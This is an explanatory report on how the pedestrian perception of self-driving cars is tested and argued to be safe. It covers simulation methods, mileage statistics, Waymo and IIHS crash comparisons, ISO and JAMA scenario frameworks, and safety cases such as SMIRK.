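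The study also compared intermittent errors with errors that lasted for a whole run. The software drew a random number in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds for intermittent errors, but only once per run for lasting ones, using the same set of probabilities. The average share of time with an error was therefore about the same, but lasting errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3, which fits the example of the missed frames.

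The average distance between the car and the nearest vehicle fell by about 1.6 metres even when the probability of an error was only 1 per cent. In the runs where a single draw decided whether an error occurred, almost none can have contained an error at that setting, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look more reliable, because collisions did not increase at 1 or 5 per cent and rose steadily at higher probabilities. All the other road users were vehicles, so the study gives no collision odds for pedestrians.

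### Finding rare failures

Ordinary random simulation measures rare failures slowly. Testers need about 1 / (P × e²) runs to measure a failure of probability P with a relative error of e. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a one-in-1,000 failure, which takes 10 million runs to measure with a relative error of 1 per cent.

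Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous conditions common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of conditions x and q(x) is the probability with which testers draw them, the estimate from N runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here I is 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the detector loses a pedestrian for more than a second in one encounter in 10,000, and the car never hits anyone otherwise. Testers force this failure in half of 1,000 runs, and 100 runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one collision in 50,000 encounters. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs for the same precision.

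In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combined adaptive sampling with a perception error model for an automatic braking system. Their software used earlier runs to choose which errors to simulate more often. They report accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of simulations.

The weights correct for the testers' choice of q, but not for mistakes in p. If the detector loses pedestrians ten times as often as it does in the model, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Testers can also miss a type of failure if they rarely sample the conditions that cause it.

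*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) explains that importance sampling also tends to do worse when a failure builds up from many small errors, and uses splitting instead. The software keeps the runs that have come closest to a violation, copies them and continues each copy with new random errors. If one run in ten gets past each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million, but no single stage needs a million runs. In the paper's tests, splitting worked better than both ordinary sampling and importance sampling.

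The best-known result in this field comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained virtual vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, the training removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues report testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than under normal traffic conditions "without loss of unbiasedness", meaning that the corrected crash rate is right on average if the underlying model of normal traffic is right.

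One study tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. A camera cannot photograph a virtual car, so the real car's software presumably received the traffic's positions directly. The speed-up in testing therefore applies mainly to how the car responds to other traffic, and much less to whether it detects that traffic.

### How realistic are simulated pedestrians?

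A simulated pedestrian can look or behave unrealistically. An image may look convincing to a person but lack the noise and blur that make a real detector fail. Petersson and colleagues say that virtual tests with clutter and obstructions would need sophisticated sensor models, which are still under development.

Behaviour is easier to measure. The same team analysed the movements of 2,199 pedestrians at a crossing in Viken, Norway, and 9,089 in Stockholm. Many in Viken took short cuts by entering the road at an angle, well outside the painted crossing. In Stockholm, people slowed down as they approached and sped up just before stepping into the road, unlike the pedestrians in typical tests. Some ran across ahead of a car. A dummy or simulated person that crosses at a right angle and a constant speed is easier to predict.

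To validate a simulator, testers repeat real drives in it and compare the results. As part of the French project PRISSMA, Mann, Horel and colleagues set out methods for judging how representative simulation tools and sensor models are. Régnier, Boudali and colleagues report the project's first tests, from early 2023, which included augmented reality and checks of whether repeated tests gave the same results.

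Validating a simulator means comparing its worst detections, and how many misses occur in a row, with those of the real car, as well as the averages. Suppose a real car on a track detects a dummy at 40 metres in 18 of 20 runs and at only 20 metres in the other two, an average of 38 metres. A simulator in which the car always detects the dummy at 38 metres has the same average. But at 50 km/h the real car would hit the dummy in two of the runs, while the simulated car would never hit it. The comparison also has to use drives that the developers did not use to build the simulator, because otherwise a match may only reflect how they tuned it.

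### Supervised driving on public roads

Road tests use real sensors and real people, so they can reveal problems nobody thought to simulate. A trained driver is supposed to step in when the software makes a mistake. But once the driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator, though the result depends on how they assume the pedestrian would have moved.

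Developers can also run new software in the background while a person or an older version drives, and record where the two disagree. This puts nobody at extra risk, but it won't reveal a pedestrian whom both miss. Finding such cases requires an independent record, such as labels that people add to the recordings afterwards.

Every software update can change how the car behaves, so earlier road tests may no longer apply. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, made some cars drive past school buses after stopping correctly. Replaying old recordings through each new version is a quick way to catch some of these changes. A recording of a car waiting behind a school bus might have shown that the new version would move off, but only if the test set had included one.

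## What do the crash records show, and how many miles are enough?

Tests before deployment can only estimate how often a self-driving car will hurt someone. After deployment, researchers can count its crashes directly, but the count means little until the car has driven a long way. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far it must drive.

### How many miles without a death

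In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, its chance of completing any one mile without a death would be R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of completing n miles would be Rⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than this, a developer needs a distance that such a fleet would complete without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

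n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. According to Waymo (2026), its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026. At that pace, it would cover the same distance in about 16 months.

If one death occurs during the test, the developer needs more miles, enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of one death or none.

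| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Passing this test shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet that really had 20 per cent fewer deaths would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that it was better. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect. By the calculation behind the table, a fleet with 80 per cent fewer deaths would have an 87 per cent chance of passing the test within 578 million miles.

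The formula also assumes that the fleet's death rate never changes, although any software update may change it. If each update restarted the count, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need 16 months without an update to drive enough miles. If all the old miles still counted, a dangerous update could go unnoticed for a long time. Neither rule is sensible, because how much the old miles should count depends on how much the update changed, which can't be determined from the crash count.

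The calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the car set off. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, instead describes work on how much driving adds to earlier confidence. Suppose a fleet's true rate is either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who had given the lower rate a 50 per cent chance should now give it 86 per cent, while someone who had given it 10 per cent should now give it only 40 per cent. Strong claims remain hard to prove this way, according to the post, because the result depends so much on the initial confidence.

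### Waymo's injury crashes

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected over fewer miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (miles without a human driver). The table compares their injury crashes with Waymo's estimate of the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The intervals are rough calculations that treat this estimate as exact.

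| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

The pedestrian interval covers the long-run averages that could plausibly have produced seven crashes. If the average over this distance were 14.4, seven or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 2.8, seven or more would be equally unlikely. Dividing these limits by 93 gives 15.5 and 3 per cent of the human rate.

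This ignores any error in the 93. It also assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, although the cars all run similar software, which changes. Even so, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the difference.

Crashes that cause serious injury or death give a much smaller sample. Waymo reports 55 fewer of them than the benchmark predicts, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies three crashes instead of 58.

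*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, applied the same method to 56.7 million miles. It found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types it studied was significantly more common than among human drivers. The website Human Progress gives the paper's reductions as 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists. These figures have hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so early luck is unlikely to explain them.

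### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its comparison covers, which don't include freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

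The benchmark also has to reflect where in a city the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2, but a robotaxi service that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.2. Waymo adjusts for this area by area. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

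Finally, Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so each reported one is counted as 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, crashes. This correction is a national average and may be wrong for pedestrians in San Francisco. Without it, the pedestrian benchmark would fall from 93 crashes to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89 per cent fewer. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

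The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so a robotaxi that somebody hits at a red light has a crash on its record. This is fair because the human figures include the same kind of crash. Both sets of figures leave out vehicles that make no contact, because police records do not count them. If a robotaxi blocks a cycle lane and a van hits a cyclist who swerves round it, the robotaxi is not counted. This omission could favour either side, because robotaxis may cause such crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

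"Average human drivers" include drunk, tired and speeding ones. The average is the right benchmark for judging the effect on a city's roads today, but a poor one for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. As a partial check, it cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than newer human-driven cars (those from 2018 to 2021).

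### Can outsiders trust the numbers?

The crash reports are public filings that NHTSA requires, and Waymo publishes a list of the ones it used, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But the mileage comes only from Waymo, which also writes the descriptions of its own crashes. The clearest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

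Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports, or 68 per cent fewer. The interval for that reduction is about 60 to 76 per cent, counting only sampling error. Many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, and IIHS did not adjust the human figure upwards, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage a little.

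The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this is a different measure, since many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Across all four cities, IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure of 82 per cent.

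Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven cars. Cautious braking may still cause some of these crashes, but it has not made them more common overall.

A better objection is that robotaxis are often empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every American operator, Jang (2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied robotaxi. In the sample used to compare severity, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes with human drivers. The share rose to 44 per cent for driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty seats explained about 42 per cent of the gap. They can't explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. Waymo also points out that its airbags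 fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by a similar 82 per cent.

Jang's preprint also shows why the companies' written descriptions of crashes should be read with caution. In 26 crashes, the form's data on points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the written descriptions classified seven of the 26 that way. Waymo's injury counts come mainly from the form's injury field, so this problem affects them less.

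The evidence also does not show how the cars would perform on freeways or in heavy snow. Neither Waymo's comparison nor IIHS's covers freeways, which account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). None of the cities has much snow.

Raw crash totals are a worse guide than any of these comparisons. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, largely because it had more cars on the road. About 41 per cent of the collisions between its cars and other vehicles or objects changed the speed of those involved by less than 1 mph. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may reflect a 2025 change to NHTSA's rules, which had previously required companies to report even trivial scrapes.

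### Other companies

According to IIHS, no other American robotaxi company publishes its driverless mileage in a form that outsiders can use. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, but gives no mileage or method.

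Tesla publishes miles per collision for FSD (Supervised), which look better than its figures for manual driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that companies tend to compare their systems with average drivers instead of similar people in similar cars. Tesla's figures also come only from supervised driving.

Chinese operators do not appear to publish the crash and mileage data needed for a comparison like Waymo's. Most of the public information is about individual events, such as a malfunction that left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan.

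Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, although both companies used cameras, lidar and radar.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One person and an animal died in a January collision in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo car and at least five other vehicles. It was the first fatal crash to involve an automated car with no safety driver. A motorcyclist died in Arizona in 2025 after hitting a Waymo car and landing in the road.

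The third crash happened in Dallas late on 7 August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Cruise crash in San Francisco began similarly, and the robotaxi's worst error came after the first impact. Knowing who caused the first impact in Dallas therefore doesn't show whether the Waymo car detected the man or responded properly afterwards.

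The first two crashes fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. If these two deaths were the only ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes rates far below and far above the human one. Waymo also says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately. Leaving out the two deaths because Waymo seems blameless would be unfair unless the human figure also left out crashes in which a driver was blameless.

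### Why few crashes do not prove good perception

An injury crash usually happens only when several things go wrong together. Suppose Waymo's cars met 20 pedestrians per mile, for a total of about 5.4 billion encounters. The software loses track of someone for more than a second in one encounter in 100,000, or 54,000 times. The person is in the car's path in one in 1,000 of those lapses, which leaves 54. Nine times in ten, the person jumps back or the car detects them just in time. The system would then have about five injury crashes, fewer than Waymo reported, despite 54,000 serious lapses.

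These numbers are invented, and the true number of lapses may be far smaller. The crash count shows only the product of the probabilities. A system that loses track of people a tenth as often would have the same crash record if those people were ten times as likely to fail to get out of the way.

Waymo's injury rate is good, and that is what matters to a passenger or a pedestrian. But the rate depends both on how often the detector fails and on how often a failure leads to injury, and the second can change with conditions. If people come to trust robotaxis and stop watching them, as Millard-Ball's argument about pedestrians suggests they might, fewer will jump out of the way. If a service moves to faster roads, the car will have less time to recover from a late detection. Either change could raise injuries even if the detector were no worse than before.

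Some errors have never appeared in the injury count, such as Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. And not every crash is a perception failure. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, Waymo says its car detected the girl promptly.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes and can reveal a problem earlier. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly notes that minor collisions, being more common than serious ones, need fewer miles for a reliable comparison. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* recommends also recording harsh braking, unsafe gaps and late manoeuvres that force other people to react.

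One common measure is time to collision, the distance to a person in the car's path divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards someone 14 metres ahead would reach them in about one second. Engineers can count how often this time falls below a chosen limit, then examine each case.

But the car usually calculates this from its own detections. If it passes within 30 centimetres of a cyclist it never detected, it records no near miss. Counting harsh braking has the same weakness, because a car that misses more people may also brake less. A sound measure needs an independent record, such as footage from roadside cameras. Companies would also have to show that near misses predict injuries. A car that often brakes late for parked vans may have many near misses and still be excellent at avoiding children.

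### The heavy tail

Developers fix the faults that crashes reveal, but whether this steadily reduces the remaining risk depends on how many kinds of rare fault there are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very rare kinds together make up a large share of the total risk.

Imagine two fleets that each have one dangerous failure per 10 million miles. The first has ten kinds of fault, each appearing on average once in 100 million miles. The second has 10,000 kinds, each appearing on average once in 100 billion miles. After 271.3 million miles, both have had about 27 failures, so their records look equally good. If engineers then permanently fix every kind of fault that has appeared, they remove about 93 per cent of the original risk in the first fleet but only about 0.3 per cent in the second, because nearly all of the second fleet's faults have yet to appear.

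A company can get some idea of which fleet it has from its past failures. The share of those failures that belong to a kind seen only once is a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. This would be about 7 per cent for the first fleet and almost 100 per cent for the second. The estimate depends on how engineers sort failures into kinds, since "did not stop for water" and "did not stop for a hazard" could count as one kind or two.

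Waymo has issued recalls over school buses, flooded roads and motorway construction zones. A heavy tail of rare situations would produce such varied failures, but three recalls are far too few to measure it. A better estimate would require Waymo's full list of failures and near misses, sorted by cause, and the miles driven on each software version.

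## How can a safety argument cover situations nobody has listed?

Crash records cover only faults that have already appeared, but when there is a heavy tail of rare faults, most of the risk may come from ones not yet seen. A company that wants to run cars without drivers therefore has to argue that they are safe in conditions it has never encountered. The car industry's older safety standard is little help here because it deals with parts that break, and a car can hit a pedestrian while every part is working.

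### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers faults such as a severed camera cable or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone (severity), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure) and whether anyone could still prevent the harm (controllability). These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. Engineers often meet them by duplicating parts, so that a second computer takes over if the first fails.

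If a network working without a fault labels a pedestrian in front of a low sun "background", an identical second computer would not help, because it would give the same label. Uber's software in Tempe was also working as designed when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), usually shortened to SOTIF, covers hazards of this kind and distinguishes two sources. An insufficiency of specification means the engineers asked for the wrong behaviour, as with Uber's rule about tracking history. A performance insufficiency means a component performs less well than the situation requires, like a camera in fog. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO is reviewing it.

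The standard sorts everything a car may meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian in clear daylight, whom tests show the car detects | Area 2: low sun behind a pedestrian, which engineers know can blind the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual umbrella that nobody tested and the car handles well | Area 3: a posture that nobody tested and the detector misses |

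The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the process as a loop. Engineers specify what the system should do, then ask what harm could follow if it did so badly. If the harm is unacceptable, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. For the camera, this might be a sun less than ten degrees above the horizon reflecting off a wet road.

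They then change the system, for example by adding radar, making the car slow down when too many pixels reach their maximum value, or excluding certain roads at sunset from the operational design domain. Verification tests whether the change works in the known hazardous conditions. Validation searches for unknown ones, for example through long supervised drives. Any that are found move from area 3 to area 2, and the process repeats until the company can justify the remaining risk. Nobody can observe area 3 directly, so its size is the hardest part to justify.

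### Deriving scenarios from physics

One way to shrink area 3 is to list scenarios systematically before anyone encounters them. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for automated driving on limited-access highways, gives a framework for this. Version 4 of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), which takes a closely related approach, adds pedestrian scenarios and extends the approach to cyclists.

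The association argues that the endless combinations of weather and traffic can interfere with driving in only a limited number of ways. It divides this interference into three groups. Perception disturbances affect what the sensors measure, traffic disturbances come from other road users, and vehicle-dynamics disturbances, such as ice or crosswind, affect how the car moves.

Radar shows how the physics shortens the list. The power of an echo is proportional to

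σ / r⁴

where σ measures how strongly the object reflects radio waves and r is its distance. If a lorry's σ is 100 times a pedestrian's and the two are side by side, the pedestrian returns 1 per cent of the lorry's echo, and the radar may lose it beneath the stronger signal. A cyclist beside a bus disappears for the same reason. Testers can therefore treat these cases as interchangeable and choose one to represent them all, provided that its range of values covers the worst that the car could meet in its operational design domain.

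The framework describes pedestrians with eight basic scenarios. The car is either at a junction or away from one. At a junction it goes straight or turns, and elsewhere it goes straight or changes lane. In each case the pedestrian is already in the car's path or enters it. Each scenario has five variables, which are the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's distances ahead and to the side, and the pedestrian's angle of movement. With ten values for each variable, the eight scenarios have 800,000 versions. The framework also describes 11 sensor disturbances in detail, and combining every version with each disturbance at a single severity gives 8.8 million. Testers can't run all of these on a track, so they concentrate on the boundary between collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid and those that nobody could. The car has to do at least as well as that driver,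 even with the sensor disturbance added.

Unlike ISO 21448, the association sorts events by whether they are reasonably foreseeable and whether they are preventable, and it evaluates only those that are both. Some of the limits come from law. In one example, the range of fog ends at 50 metres' visibility because authorities close roads below that. But fog can thicken before anyone closes the road, so the car still needs a safe response outside the range.

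The association also leaves each company to decide, as a matter of competition, how to guard against dangers that have not yet materialised, such as a lorry whose load looks likely to fall. Slowing down beside a queue of cars outside a school, before any child appears, is arguably the same kind of precaution. Leaving out such precautions is a serious omission, because in Santa Monica a slightly lower approach speed could have mattered more than the robotaxi's quick reaction.

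### What the coverage check establishes

The association compared its scenarios with crash records to check for gaps. For cyclists in Japan, 129,312 crash scenes fitted the framework and 200 lacked the detail needed to classify them, which it reports as 99.85 per cent coverage. The figure is less impressive given how broad the categories are, since any cyclist who was riding straight, changing lane or turning fits somewhere, whatever caused the crash. The 200 are essentially the scenes in which the record gives the movement as "other". A crash at a dark junction can therefore fit a category without any guarantee that someone will test those conditions.

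For pedestrians, the association compared types of crash instead of counting crashes, using classifications from Japan, Australia and an international database. Every type fitted except two from Japan, in which a vehicle reversed into someone. The association excluded these because they happened off public roads, in places such as car parks. But robotaxis also use car parks, and they sometimes reverse, as the Zoox car did to get out of the smoke it had driven into.

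The framework did less well on German motorway crashes, covering about 90 per cent of 7,567. The rest included crashes involving wrong-way drivers, vehicles parked illegally on the hard shoulder, and animals. The association considers many of these crashes hard for a car to prevent, which may be true, but self-driving cars will still encounter these hazards.

None of these comparisons tests the list of perception disturbances, because crash records rarely include what a lidar or radar would have measured. The association itself notes that public driving data often lack the causes of perception errors. Physics also can't predict everything a neural network has failed to learn. For example, a detector may miss a wheelchair user even when the light is perfect and the camera receives an excellent signal.

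### Estimating the chance of something new

Counting the kinds of failure seen only once, which gives a rough idea of how many future failures will be new, also works for hours of driving. Suppose a company's test cars drive for 10,000 hours, and engineers record every kind of hazardous condition they meet. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next hour will bring a new kind:

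kinds seen once / hours driven = 12 / 10,000 = 0.0012

Any of the 10,000 hours can be treated as if it came last. It would have brought something new only if it contained a condition that appears in no other hour. Twelve hours did (if no two of the 12 kinds fell in the same hour), so the chance is 12 in 10,000. Conditions that appeared many times don't affect the result.

At that rate, a new kind turns up about once every 833 hours of driving, which a fleet of 100 cars would complete in a little over eight hours. The estimate is rough, because the count of 12 could easily have been 7 or 20 by chance. Allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.0021 per hour.

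The estimate also assumes that somebody notices each hazardous condition, even if no crash follows, that engineers sort conditions into kinds consistently, and that the software stays the same. It gives the chance of meeting a new kind of hazard, which is very different from the chance of hurting someone.

Above all, the estimate assumes that the next hour comes from the same mix of roads, weather and people as the previous 10,000. Moving to a new city breaks this assumption. If one hour in 50 there brings a hazardous condition that never occurs in the old city, such as snow piled over the kerbs, the chance of something new is at least 0.02, about 17 times the estimate. More driving in the old city would make the estimate more precise, but no more accurate for the new one. A better guide is how many new kinds of hazardous condition appeared in the first thousand hours after each earlier move,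 though a company that has moved only four or five times has little data to use.

### A safety case for detecting pedestrians

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its robotaxi, travelling at up to 50 km/h, detects every pedestrian in view in time to stop. The company would need to define "in time" with a number, such as a distance of 30 metres.

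| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres is enough to stop | Track tests in which the car stops within 21 metres | The tests took place on a dry road |
| The car detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians by 30 metres in all listed conditions | Results for each condition and group of people | The test included only 20 wheelchair users |
| The car slows down when its sensors deteriorate | Tests with fog, dirt and glare | Nobody tested smoke |
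| Unlisted hazardous conditions are rare | A Good-Turing estimate from supervised driving | The service is about to open in another city |

The doubts are as important as the evidence. The first one defeats its sub-claim, because the Japanese framework takes a friction coefficient of 0.3 as the lower limit for wet roads, and at that friction, with a half-second reaction, the car needs about 40 metres to stop. The company could answer by capping the speed at 43 km/h on slippery roads, which brings the stopping distance back to 30 metres. It could answer the doubt about wheelchair users by including more of them in its tests. A certificate that small pixel changes cannot alter a label would support only a small part of the second sub-claim. Somebody has to openly accept the risk from any doubt that remains.

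Three more documents guide this work for automated driving. UL 4600, an American standard now in at least its third edition (2023), covers the safety case. It lists topics and common mistakes, and a company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply, but the standard doesn't specify how well the car must drive. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting of the original version. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, UL 4600 explicitly covers problems with neural networks such as vulnerability to adversarial inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with AI components in road vehicles, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks specific to machine learning. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. PAS and TS documents are specifications that rank below a full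 international standard.

### A complete case in public

Companies seldom publish their full safety cases, so the one Borg and colleagues built for SMIRK is unusually useful. SMIRK is an SAE Level 1 driver-assistance system that brakes automatically for pedestrians on rural roads, and it exists only in a simulator. A radar detects an object, a neural network determines from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, and a filter rejects detections that don't resemble the training data, to prevent unnecessary braking.

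The team built the safety case for a simulated brake for country roads using AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. In its six stages, engineers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, justify the data, train the model, verify it on data that had no influence on the training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with its own argument, and together they call for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

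In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the cones, spheres and other simple shapes that the team put in its way. These results are weak evidence about real streets, because a simulator contains only what somebody has added to it.

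The verification results show what the filter cost.

| | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but also rejected some real people, nearly all of them men. With the filter, the system missed 3.8 per cent of the men and 0.13 per cent of the women. The data seem to contain only about eight simulated people, so one man's clothes might explain the difference, but it isn't visible in the overall figure, which is within its limit. The system also missed 22 per cent of partly hidden pedestrians, which barely affects the average because they appear in only 0.5 per cent of the images.

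The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows such runs of misses 1 per cent of the time, while the table of results allows 3 per cent. SMIRK with its filter meets only the 3 per cent limit. The discrepancy may be a slip in the text, but runs of misses matter more than isolated ones.

The hazard analysis also relies on the driver, who can still brake if SMIRK misses someone. A robotaxi has no driver, so its safety case needs much stronger evidence about misses than SMIRK's did.

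### Adding attackers to the argument

ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but leaves out deliberate attacks, and so does the SMIRK case. In April 2026 Pavlitska and colleagues proposed a workflow that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard. Engineers describe the perception system once, then follow two parallel tracks. The safety track rates severity, exposure and controllability, while the security track rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. Engineers then compare the goals from the two tracks.

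The team applied this to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy demand for computing, decisions that nobody can explain, physically implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Several of these can lead to the same failure either by accident or through a deliberate attack. A network may miss an unfamiliar object whether it fell off a lorry or somebody put it on the road on purpose. Changing scenes can slow the network down, and an attacker could try to do the same with flickering lights.

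Combining the two analyses matters for the estimates above because exposure ratings and the Good-Turing method both assume that rare conditions stay rare, whereas an attacker who discovers such a condition can repeat it every day. The workflow's ratings are less persuasive than its structure, because they cover only cameras and rest on the researchers' judgement rather than incident data.

### Arguments written to persuade

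In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

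The temptation is stronger for a robotaxi company, because its own staff write the safety case and its revenue depends on the conclusion. Fear of liability can also make a case less open. SMIRK's industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, even though SMIRK will never control a real car.

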